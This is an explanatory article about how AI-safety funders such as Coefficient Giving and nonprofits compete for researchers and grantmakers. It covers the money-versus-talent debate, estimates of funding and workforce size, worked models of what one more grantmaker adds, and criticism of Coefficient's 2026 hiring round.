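# How AI-safety funders and nonprofits compete with frontier labs and other foundations for researchers and grantmakers

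## Employers, jobs and money in AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Technical researchers study how AI models behave and how to control them, while policy specialists work on laws, standards and institutions. Philanthropists fund much of this work, and companies, universities and governments fund the rest. They all recruit from a small pool of experienced people. For about a decade, people in and around the field have argued over whether it lacks money or staff.

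### The employers and the jobs

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ their own safety researchers. Teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test and study the models their colleagues build. Research nonprofits do similar work from outside. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), for example, has 35 staff in Berkeley, California, and evaluates new models from the big AI companies, according to a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

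Universities employ professors who supervise doctoral students on safety topics, sometimes in dedicated groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments began hiring later. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government, and several other countries have set up comparable bodies. These institutes had to find hundreds of people willing to pass up well-paid corporate jobs. Many came from nonprofits and had trained with funding from philanthropic grants, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an August 2026 guide by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on high-impact careers.

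The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smaller funders include Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and teams. Funders pay the salaries of nonprofit researchers and also hire people with similar expertise as grantmakers, since a grantmaker needs to know the field. Some grantmakers also recruit for the organisations they support. 80,000 Hours describes one who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation.

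A researcher designs and runs studies of AI systems and writes up the results. A research manager supervises researchers, helps them choose problems and keeps their projects moving. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what employers have published about their hiring, points out that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. A policy specialist turns technical risks into rules, standards or advice that officials can use. The work is often based in Washington or Brussels and sometimes requires a particular citizenship or a security clearance. A grantmaker finds people and projects for a donor to support, checks their plans and track record, recommends whether to fund them, and advises them afterwards. Employers hire generalists for their judgment and organisational skill to run everything from recruitment to training programmes.

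### Money or people

The argument over whether money or staff is scarcer began in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Money was clearly scarcer in the movement's first years. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, the organisation's co-founder recalled that around 2012 there were interested people but hardly any funds. 80,000 Hours paid its own staff about £15,000 a year.

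By 2015 large donors had arrived, and 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that many causes now needed workers more than donations. By its test, a cause has a "talent gap" in a skill if one more paid worker with that skill would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. To show how large the difference could be, 80,000 Hours had asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors named sums in the millions.

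AI safety was one of the article's main examples. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining good proposals. Other wealthy donors wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few. According to the article, higher salaries probably wouldn't help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people wanted to do the work.

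*EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a 2018 forum post, argued that the balance between money and talent differed from cause to cause, so a general claim about the movement misled people choosing careers. It judged that earning money to give away was still a very good choice for anyone who put global poverty first. 80,000 Hours largely agreed. By April 2019 it had published a list of misconceptions that its own term had encouraged, and it preferred to name the specific skills in short supply. For AI, the shortages included machine-learning researchers who could define new lines of work and people who could run a nonprofit of fewer than 50 staff. 80,000 Hours also warned that a shortage does not make jobs easy to get. If a typical employer accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire still rejects most of them.

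80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that about $46 billion was committed to effective altruism, and that this had grown by 37% a year since 2015 while the number of committed people had grown more slowly. It illustrated the gap with admittedly rough numbers. If the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 people in 2015, employing 30% of them at $100,000 each would cost $75 million a year. At a 2% return, the $10 billion could yield $200 million a year indefinitely, leaving $125 million a year with nobody in the movement to spend it on. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, wages would be $225 million and income $1 billion, so the surplus would grow to $775 million. The calculation covers every cause from malaria to AI, and counts only people already in the movement. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that donors could also pay outsiders, such as academics, but thought they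 would miss some of the best opportunities by doing so.

About $16.5 billion of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the estimate came with a warning that this fortune could easily fall by 80%. The fortune kept growing for a year. In February 2022 FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund, which aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. MacAskill (2022), in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, wrote that spending so much well would be an enormous challenge in areas such as AI risk, where few organisations could absorb it. MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the movement and advised the fund, also reported that it had rejected over 95% of the applications in its recent open call. The fund had many applicants but too few projects that met its standard.

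FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. By then, the Future Fund had given over $190 million to causes including AI and pandemic preparedness, and observers had expected it to supply up to 40% of effective altruism's grants that year for safeguarding the long-term future, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). The fund's leaders resigned together and said it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, according to Kahn's Fortune article *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022).

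In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked projects to fund, but that within a month or two they had begun to lack money instead. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, but the Long-Term Future Fund's experience supports his claim. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, the fund's 2023 appeal to donors, reports that the evaluator Lawrence Chan wanted to support between a third and a half of the AI safety projects in one batch, far more than the fund could afford. The fund's manager Linchuan Zhang, who writes as Linch (2023), was seeking about $2.7 million for the next six months, and reported on 13 September that the worst of the funding gap had closed.

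Even in that lean year, the biggest funder, Open Philanthropy, was short of staff. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, which also quotes Wentworth, quotes Ajeya Cotra, then Open Philanthropy's only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety. She said in September 2023 that all of its AI teams were understaffed and could not evaluate every plausible grant. Small funds that depended on other people's donations had run out of money, while Open Philanthropy had too few people to spend what it had.

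By 2026 employers were again complaining of a shortage of staff. Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote in a spring notice for more than ten posts that "our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." In August METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money it needed and would like to be many times larger, but could not find the staff, even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界. Both organizations were recruiting at the time, which gave them a reason to stress the need for applicants, but they are also best placed to know how hard their own posts are to fill.

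### How much money

Published totals for AI safety funding are hard to compare because they cover different donors and sometimes different causes. The 2024 figure in the table below comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a tally built from grant records.

| Year | Amount | Who gave it | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | All donors | AI safety | 80,000 Hours |
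| 2024 | About $111 million | Philanthropic funders, plus some government and company grants | AI safety | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2025 | Over $400 million | Coefficient Giving alone | AI safety | 80,000 Hours |
| 2026 (planned) | Around $1 billion | Coefficient Giving alone | AI safety and catastrophic biological risks | Coefficient Giving |

The 2024 total includes $10 million from a programme of the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy accounts for $63.6 million of it, so its giving appears to have risen more than sixfold in a single year. Some of that jump may come from the counting. The 2025 figure is one that Coefficient shared privately with the writer of the 80,000 Hours guide, a former employee, and had not published by August 2026. (Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder.)

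80,000 Hours gives the 2026 figure as "over $1 billion" in a passage about AI safety, but in its own notice Coefficient spreads around $1 billion across AI safety and biosecurity without saying how much each will get. Comparing the 2026 figure with the $400 million for 2025 therefore overstates the growth in AI safety funding by an unknown amount. The longer trend holds either way, since one funder now spends more than forty times as much in a year as all donors together gave in 2017. Many also expect a further wave of giving from AI companies and their staff.

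### How many people

A 2022 count found about 400 people working on AI safety. In 2025 the same author estimated 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs. Both figures appear in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a forum discussion. For the 2025 count, the author searched the web for organisations that work on safety, visited their websites and estimated the relevant staff at each, using published research as a guide to team size at the large companies.

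This method works best for organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. It misses many Chinese research groups, as well as university researchers who split their time between general and safety work on language models. The count included 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one of the center's members thought 18 was closer. The author suspected that academic numbers had grown faster than those at dedicated organisations. The method also overcounts in some cases. The count included 25 people at a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, although a member of its staff guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI.

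Safety staff at frontier labs are even harder to count from outside. The 2025 estimate put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40. When the labs declined to give figures, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff. Her March 2026 column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reported 119 people at Anthropic and 373 across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows and even participants in bug-bounty schemes, who report software flaws for a reward. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the numbers were too low, but none gave its own. The gap between 40 and 119 probably comes mostly from different definitions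 of safety work, and Anthropic argues that all its main teams do such work.

No reliable count of the AI safety workforce exists for 2026, and Zurek lists one among the field's greatest needs. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships this year. Many newcomers enter AI safety through these paid, mentored programmes, which last weeks or months. This year's graduates would outnumber the 2025 workforce by about two to one. Many of them are junior and need supervision, so they add to the demand for senior researchers before they can help meet it. Grantmakers remain rare at any level of seniority, and Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 worldwide.

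### Counterfactual value and replaceability

Whether it matters that a particular person takes a job depends on the counterfactual value, which is the difference between what happens if they take it and what would have happened if they had not. Replaceability is how much of their contribution the next-best available candidate would have made. 80,000 Hours describes the problem more loosely, as the chance that someone else would do your job if you did not.

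Suppose a town swimming pool hires Maria as an instructor, and she teaches 40 children to swim over the summer. If she had turned the job down, the pool would have hired Tom, who would have taught 30. Maria is fairly replaceable, since Tom could have made three quarters of her contribution, and ten more children learn to swim because the pool hired her. If Tom had fallen below the pool's hiring bar, the standard below which an employer leaves a post empty, the pool would have cancelled the lessons, and all 40 children would have learned to swim because it hired Maria.

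The pool's gain can differ from the counterfactual value, which includes the effects on everyone. Suppose Maria would otherwise have taught 25 children at a pool in the next town, nobody can take over those lessons, and Tom finds no other teaching work. With Maria in the new job, 40 children learn to swim. Without the move, Tom would have taught 30 and Maria 25, for a total of 55. The pool that hired Maria therefore teaches ten more children, but 15 fewer learn to swim across the two towns. The same arithmetic applies when a foundation hires a nonprofit's research lead or a lab hires from a university, though good research is much harder to count.

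## The funders' case: too few grantmakers leave money unspent

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (13 May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving who posts as lukeprog, argues that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He says Coefficient regularly ends hiring rounds with fewer people than it planned for, so if a strong candidate turns the job down, it often hires nobody instead. The money that person would have handled then usually goes unspent for another year, though it can still be granted later.

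Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars in grants and investments into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the Good Ventures endowment at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna want to give most of this away as fast as they can, but their wealth keeps growing. They also support other causes, and global health has received the largest share of their giving so far.

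The usual count of grantmakers comes from Julian Hazell, who worked on Coefficient's AI governance team for two and a half years. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, published on 30 March 2026, Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in closely related jobs raises the total to 70–90. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Hazell also reported regularly seeing Coefficient reject proposals that plausibly met its standard, or leave them in the queue too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. Ideas for new projects went unexplored for the same reason.

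Both writers had an interest in attracting candidates. Muehlhauser was filling posts on his own team. Critics dispute the hiring standards that left so few acceptable candidates among more than 1,500 applicants. Hazell had just left Coefficient and was about to join the Astralis Foundation, a smaller AI safety funder. Neither says how many good projects Coefficient lost because it had too few staff.

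### From application to grant

In passive grantmaking, applicants send in proposals and a grantmaker judges and reshapes them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance asks applicants to start with a short expression of interest, which should take no more than an hour. Staff look mainly at whether the project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, what the applicant has done before and how sound their judgment seems. Those who pass write a full proposal, which takes another two to six hours. If that looks promising, a grantmaker investigates, discusses the plan with the applicant and settles a budget. A first grant typically provides $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and Coefficient may renew it with more money if the work goes well.

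The investigation can change the project considerably. According to Hazell, a grantmaker might propose expanding one part of the work and shrinking another, suggest an extra hire, or make the second half of the money conditional on milestones. Grantmakers also consult former colleagues and neutral experts, because applicants may present their record too favourably, as 80,000 Hours notes. The grantmaker then writes a recommendation for whoever approves the grant. By September 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

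MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), now one of the field's main fellowships, began with students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who thought there should be a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates the funder's first grant, of $250,000, to 2019, when the programme was still a side project. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists three grants for the second cohort, totalling $1,008,127.

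MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure does not show how many would have entered the field anyway. The letter's author, Coefficient's chief executive Alexander Berger, discloses that his wife works at MATS.

Active grantmaking begins before anyone applies. Staff identify a gap in the field, outline a project to fill it, search for someone to run it and help that person get started. Muehlhauser's list of missing projects includes a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for verifying agreements about AI.

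80,000 Hours gives an example from Hazell's time at Coefficient. Hazell had noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety, and thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), then focused on research, could run one that taught practical policy skills. IAPS had considered the idea before, but decided to launch the fellowship because Hazell suggested it and provided a grant.

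Some grants combine the two approaches. Jason Gross asked Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical AI safety team, for $10,000 of computing power to run an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger. After several conversations, Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, received $1 million to start something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They later founded a company, Theorem. According to Mendel, they say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

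### Why Coefficient closed an open call

Active grantmaking takes more staff time per dollar because no applicant arrives with a problem, a plan and a willingness to carry it out. The grantmaker has to study the field, design the project and find a founder, and the search may fail. Renewals are much easier. Coefficient had already funded Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, for four years when it recently recommended a grant of $68 million over three years. Berger writes in the letter that creating a new organisation is "far more labor intensive per dollar moved at the beginning" but can be worth the effort later if the organisation grows.

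On 25 January 2026, Coefficient closed its AI governance call so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. Muehlhauser wrote that he would rather have had enough people to do both. In March, Berger warned that the emphasis on new organisations might keep AI giving from rising dramatically that year.

It rose dramatically anyway. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and by September it was on track to exceed $1 billion for the year, with biosecurity counted separately. (On these figures its AI giving roughly doubled in 2025, so most of the sixfold jump suggested by public grant records was an artefact of the counting.)

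Part of the increase came from faster procedures and bigger grants. Coefficient shortened its investigations and removed some approval steps. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant exceeded the $157 million that Coefficient's technical safety team gave in all of 2025 across more than 200 grants.

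A funder's total spending is therefore a poor guide to how short-staffed it is, since a few very large grants can move money quickly. In September, Coefficient still described staff time as the main limit on its impact. Now that Coefficient is spending the money, this is best understood as a limit on how many good projects it can find, improve or create.

The same month, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. Some other funders rely more on applicants' own ideas. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, and invites applicants to propose the projects. EA Funds, which is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a new Transformative AI Fund, plans to take applications at any time. It expects many of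 its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. A funder that closes its open call saves staff time but may never hear of such projects.

### What one more grantmaker adds

If 50 grantmakers direct $1 billion a year, the average is $20 million each. Hazell's range of 30 to 60 people gives an average between $17 million and $33 million. Muehlhauser's figure of more than $30 million for a new hire is plausible because Coefficient provides most of the field's philanthropic money but employs only some of its grantmakers. Its technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025, an average of over $50 million each for that year.

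The average amount granted per grantmaker doesn't measure how much another hire would add. If a fifty-first grantmaker joined and only took over other people's grants, the total would stay at $1 billion and the average would still be $19.6 million. Mendel offers some evidence that the total does rise with staff numbers. The technical team tripled its headcount in about a year and roughly tripled its grants, and it thought the quality had held up. But the team also issued a large new call for proposals and simplified its approvals in that period, so the extra staff probably explain only part of the growth.

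Suppose a new grantmaker recommends $30 million in grants, and colleagues or other funders would have made half of them that year anyway. The hire then accounts for $15 million of additional spending. Without the hire, however, Coefficient would still have that $15 million a year later. If waiting a year would have made the money 30% less useful, the hire has added as much value as a $4.5 million donation. The calculation is:

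value added = grants recommended × share nobody else would have made that year × share of value lost by waiting

Nobody has published reliable figures for the last two terms, so the table uses illustrative ones. Each entry starts from the same $30 million.

| Value lost by waiting a year | 25% of grants would have happened anyway | 50% would have happened anyway | 75% would have happened anyway |
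|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.25 million | $1.5 million | $0.75 million |
| 30% | $6.75 million | $4.5 million | $2.25 million |
| 100% | $22.5 million | $15 million | $7.5 million |

Even the smallest figure exceeds the top salary METR advertised, so another grantmaker could easily be worth hiring. But the full $30 million counts only if none of the grants would have been made otherwise and delayed money is worth nothing.

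The harm from delaying a grant varies greatly between projects. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major lab and received seed money to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Brewer thought a slower decision would probably have meant no grant. Even then, Coefficient would have kept the money for something else, so the loss would have been the difference in value between the new organisation and the next-best use. An established organisation with a year's money in the bank may lose very little from a delay.

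Coefficient Giving argues that money is generally worth more now than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If transformative AI may arrive within a few years, as many of its staff believe, a one-year delay would use up a large part of the time left. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raises the possibility that AI companies lose most of their value. Many safety donors have fortunes tied to AI, so money they hold back could lose value. One of the people Chen consulted replied that funding might matter less if that happened.

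Muehlhauser's "another year" may also be too short. If donors' money grows faster than the number of grantmakers, next year's staff will have to handle this year's backlog as well as the new money, and some of it could go unspent for much longer.

The result depends heavily on whether Coefficient would have left the post empty. *Quantifying the impact of grantmaking career paths*, an older model, assumes that someone else would have filled it. Its author had never worked as a grantmaker and spent a couple of hours on the numbers. The model counts only the 13% or so of one person's grants that need real deliberation, on the grounds that any competent grantmaker would decide the rest the same way. It then multiplies by the new hire's skill relative to the replacement's, which averages 1.2, which gives $5.7 million a year.

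That figure is probably too high on the model's own assumptions, because it includes what the replacement would have achieved anyway. Counting only the extra 0.2 lowers it to about $1 million. (The author separately adds about $30 million for improvements to colleagues' and grantees' work, which is even harder to estimate.) If nobody else would have taken the job, the new hire deserves much more credit, because even the easy grants might have had to wait.

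None of these calculations accounts for what the grantmaker would have done in another job. In the comments under Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch calculated that there were about 1,400 people working in AI safety and some 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. That is about three organisations of average size, which seemed to him a light load. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the count of workers was too low, and that the comparison left out people who could enter the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch answered that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, some grantmakers should perhaps run projects themselves. Hazell partly agrees, and thinks founding and expanding very ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking.

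### Whether the best grants would happen anyway

An extra grantmaker matters less if the best proposals are so obviously good that someone will fund them anyway. They would then affect only borderline grants, where wrongly funding or rejecting a proposal does little harm.

Mendel replies that many of the best proposals exist because of grantmakers. Mendel spends most of the job seeking better proposals by describing the research Coefficient wants, pitching ideas to researchers and pushing applicants towards more ambitious plans. Hazell adds that the case for a grant may be obvious only to someone who has spent months studying a narrow area. The chief executive who approves it may lack that background, so a specialist has to explain why it is worth funding. Berger writes that many of Coefficient's best grants were far above its standard, but that staff first had to recruit a founder or in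 effect build the organisation.

These replies are most convincing for active grantmaking. There is less evidence that many excellent applications go unread for lack of staff. Favaloro, a technical safety grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by "how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found. In that situation, more staff would help only if they could produce better projects.

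The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that money needed to go unspent. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if this works.

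Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still need money. Coefficient may have funded it recently and have no time to reconsider it, or may not have reached it yet. More grantmakers would help in both cases. The organisation may also want to depend less on Coefficient, or its extra spending may do some good but not meet Coefficient's standard. Hiring would not solve either of these problems. He added that new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which need far more time and knowledge than choosing among applications.

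The case for hiring many more grantmakers therefore depends largely on how well active grantmaking works. One commenter under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* expected active grantmaking to be very hard and wanted much more evidence of success before joining. The published evidence is mainly selected successes, such as Theorem and the IAPS fellowship, with no count of founder searches that failed. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and advises serious candidates to ask grantmakers privately for more examples. The secrecy may be justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking the success rate.

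80,000 Hours also warns that an unfunded proposal may have been a bad one. Some grantmakers told it they regretted particular grants, such as those for advocacy that caused a political backlash and weak research that discredited a promising approach. A new hire who speeds up $30 million in grants can also speed up such harm.

### What grantmakers dislike about the job

Hazell took the job at Coefficient partly because it was the only AI safety job available and his savings were running out. He came to think highly of the work, but he and the grantmakers 80,000 Hours interviewed describe drawbacks that may help explain why experienced people hesitate to take grantmaking jobs.

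Researchers often want to spend months on a single question, while a grantmaker has to know a little about many subjects and defer to other people on most of them. Mendel, who came from theoretical research, doesn't expect to put his name on a paper in the foreseeable future, though he enjoys grantmaking more than he expected. Much of the work is private, so even a very good grant may earn its grantmaker little recognition, and the experience may not count for much outside AI safety. Active grantmaking can be especially frustrating because the tasks are so loosely defined that grantmakers can easily spend weeks without making progress.

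Because grantmakers control funding, applicants may also flatter them, exaggerate achievements or treat a passing remark as a condition of a grant. Grantmakers sometimes have to refuse people whose jobs depend on the grant, and Hazell found this hardest when the real reason was a lack of time to consider the proposal. Donors can rule out projects that a grantmaker believes in, as Good Ventures did when it stopped funding some causes Coefficient had supported. Grantmakers keep noticing gaps they could fill themselves if they quit, and several told 80,000 Hours that they found this stressful.

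## The critics' case: employers create part of the shortage

Grantmaking attracts many applicants. Coefficient Giving's spring 2026 hiring round drew more than 1,500 applications, which critics cite as evidence that employers cause part of the shortage they complain about.

### The 2026 hiring round

Coefficient Giving wanted to fill at least ten posts on five teams working on AI and catastrophic biological risks. Most were for grantmakers, and at least three were for senior generalists, such as a chief of staff for Muehlhauser. The job notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, listed starting pay from $151,800 for the most junior grantmakers to $319,500 for the most senior. A few posts had narrow requirements, such as fluent Mandarin for the China specialist. Most did not require deep technical expertise, and Coefficient encouraged people to apply even if they doubted they were qualified.

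Muehlhauser announced that Coefficient had extended the application deadline from 17 May to 24 May "due to insufficient applications", and told readers that applying could change how many people it hired. On 25 June a commenter under his post, using the name Schizoid Rentoid, quoted a rejection email for the same jobs. According to the email, Coefficient had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. Coefficient gave no individual feedback, but listed what had helped candidates stand out: previous involvement in AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, strong project proposals, and good performance on a short assignment.

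Both of Coefficient's statements may be true, although the commenter concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary. People often apply in the last days before a deadline, so Coefficient may have had far fewer applications when it extended the deadline than it eventually received. It may also have had many applications overall but few for its senior and specialist posts. Muehlhauser did not say how many had arrived or how many would have been enough. Another commenter suspected that Coefficient had extended the deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive, but offered no evidence.

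Coefficient Giving did not say in its monthly updates through the autumn how many people it had hired from the round. If it filled exactly ten posts, it hired one applicant in 150. By summer it was recruiting similar people again. Its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* sought several grantmakers for a new team in Washington, with a deadline of 2 August. The spring round may have left posts empty, or Coefficient may have expanded its plans after hiring Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to lead its policy work.

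### Whether the hiring bar is too high

Robi Rahman, another commenter, asked why Coefficient didn't offer the job to the runner-up when its first choice said no. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that it hires nobody below its bar for overall fit, and often too few candidates clear that bar. He said it keeps the bar high for several reasons, including that managers' time is scarce too.

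Critics found this hard to reconcile with his warning that millions would go unspent for a year. Rahman wrote that if managers were scarce, Coefficient should hire more of them. Another commenter feared that some staff enjoyed belonging to an exclusive organisation and set the hiring bar higher than the work required.

Hiring more managers is hard. Hazell wrote that Coefficient has little trouble attracting bright young applicants, but that people who can manage others, set a strategy and build a team are much rarer. He also pointed out that a research organisation can check a new researcher's work before releasing it, whereas a busy manager can't easily check a new grantmaker's judgment of a project, and a mistake can do far more harm. One commenter cited Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked terrible in hindsight, as evidence that grantmaking needs care.

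Coefficient Giving accepts that it loses some candidates by hiring cautiously. Its recruiting lead, Phil Zealley, said in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) that it would sometimes "rather lose someone over time constraints than hire without good information". Its staff review every application by hand, and grading the work tests for one round can take a week.

Even so, Hazell thinks Coefficient has probably hired too slowly. Its catastrophic-risk staff doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of roughly 2 to 2.5 over the next three years. Its AI giving doubled in 2025 alone. Hazell ran hiring rounds at Coefficient and still thinks highly of it, so his criticism is more credible than a rejected applicant's.

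Muehlhauser denied that the bar requires long experience. He named four people, including Hazell, whom his team hired during or soon after their studies. Within 18 months, all four had directed large sums and contributed to strategy. (A commenter noted that they had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.) But all four had cleared the bar, so their success is weak evidence about how someone just below it would have done.

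### When leaving a post empty makes sense

Suppose the best remaining candidate falls below the bar but would recommend $10 million in good grants in the first year. Colleagues or other funders would have made half of those grants anyway, and a year's delay would have cost the other half 30% of their value. By the formula in the previous section, the hire adds:

$10 million × 50% × 30% = $1.5 million

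Salary and overheads account for $200,000 of that. The new grantmaker also needs five hours a week from a manager, or 240 hours over 48 working weeks. If the manager would otherwise spend this time on grants, and adds $4.5 million of value in a full year of 1,800 hours, each hour is worth $2,500 and supervision costs $600,000.

This leaves $700,000. Coefficient should make the offer only if it expects the candidate to waste less than that on bad grants. The table gives the net value of the hire for different amounts of supervision and waste. All the inputs are made up, since Coefficient has published no estimates.

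| Manager's time per week | $250,000 wasted on bad grants | $500,000 wasted | $1 million wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | +$810,000 | +$560,000 | +$60,000 |
| 5 hours | +$450,000 | +$200,000 | −$300,000 |
| 10 hours | −$150,000 | −$400,000 | −$900,000 |

Muehlhauser's point about managers therefore has some force. A hire who needs ten hours of help a week loses value even with few bad grants. But Muehlhauser also expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. If someone just below the bar could do that, they would add $4.5 million. With five hours of supervision a week, they could waste up to $3.7 million before it would be better to leave the post empty. Rejecting candidates who would be half as good becomes harder to justify as Coefficient claims more for each new grantmaker.

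Bad grants can also do more damage than the money they waste. If a $500,000 grant provokes a political backlash that sets other projects back by $5 million, it cancels the benefit of even the more productive hire. A funder that expects weaker staff to make such grants has good reason to keep its hiring bar high.

The example also covers only one year. New staff usually need less supervision in their second year, so a hire who loses $300,000 at first may soon make up for it. But if the hire goes badly, the manager may spend many more hours trying to fix the problem.

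Peter Slattery, who had discussed the problem with Coefficient staff, suggested starting more people on very small grants or part-time work and giving larger budgets to those who did well. A small budget would limit how much money a bad grantmaker could waste, and Coefficient would learn more about each person than it can from a work test. The trials would still need supervision, so they would help most if candidates could work mostly on their own.

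### Part-time evaluators

Scott Alexander's question about the Survival and Flourishing Fund poses a dilemma. The fund uses temporary evaluators who may not have long experience in AI safety. If they choose grants well, Coefficient should be able to do the same. If the work is too hard for them, the fund is doing harm and should stop. Alexander said he would want to know so that he could stop supporting it.

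Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still lack money because it wants other donors or is waiting for a review, which offers a way out of the dilemma. Wanting other donors seems to be common. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from a single source such as Good Ventures. A dollar from another funder can therefore allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more dollar, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund can do a lot of good even when its choices are easy. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five organisations Alexander named, most of them within the past year.

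Muehlhauser doubted some of the fund's grantees because of things he knew about them, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have decided differently. He didn't name the grantees, so outsiders can't judge whether the extra investigation would have been worth the delay. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the fund why each organisation still needed money. This would save the evaluators some work and help them avoid projects that Coefficient had good reason to turn down.

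As far as Muehlhauser knew, nearly all the fund's grants went to projects that had applied, so its temporary evaluators could not replace the people he wanted for active grantmaking. But they could take over some applications and renewals, leaving permanent staff more time to look for founders. Another commenter, David T, observed that funders in other fields commonly use part-time outside reviewers, though he thought independent AI specialists might be harder to find.

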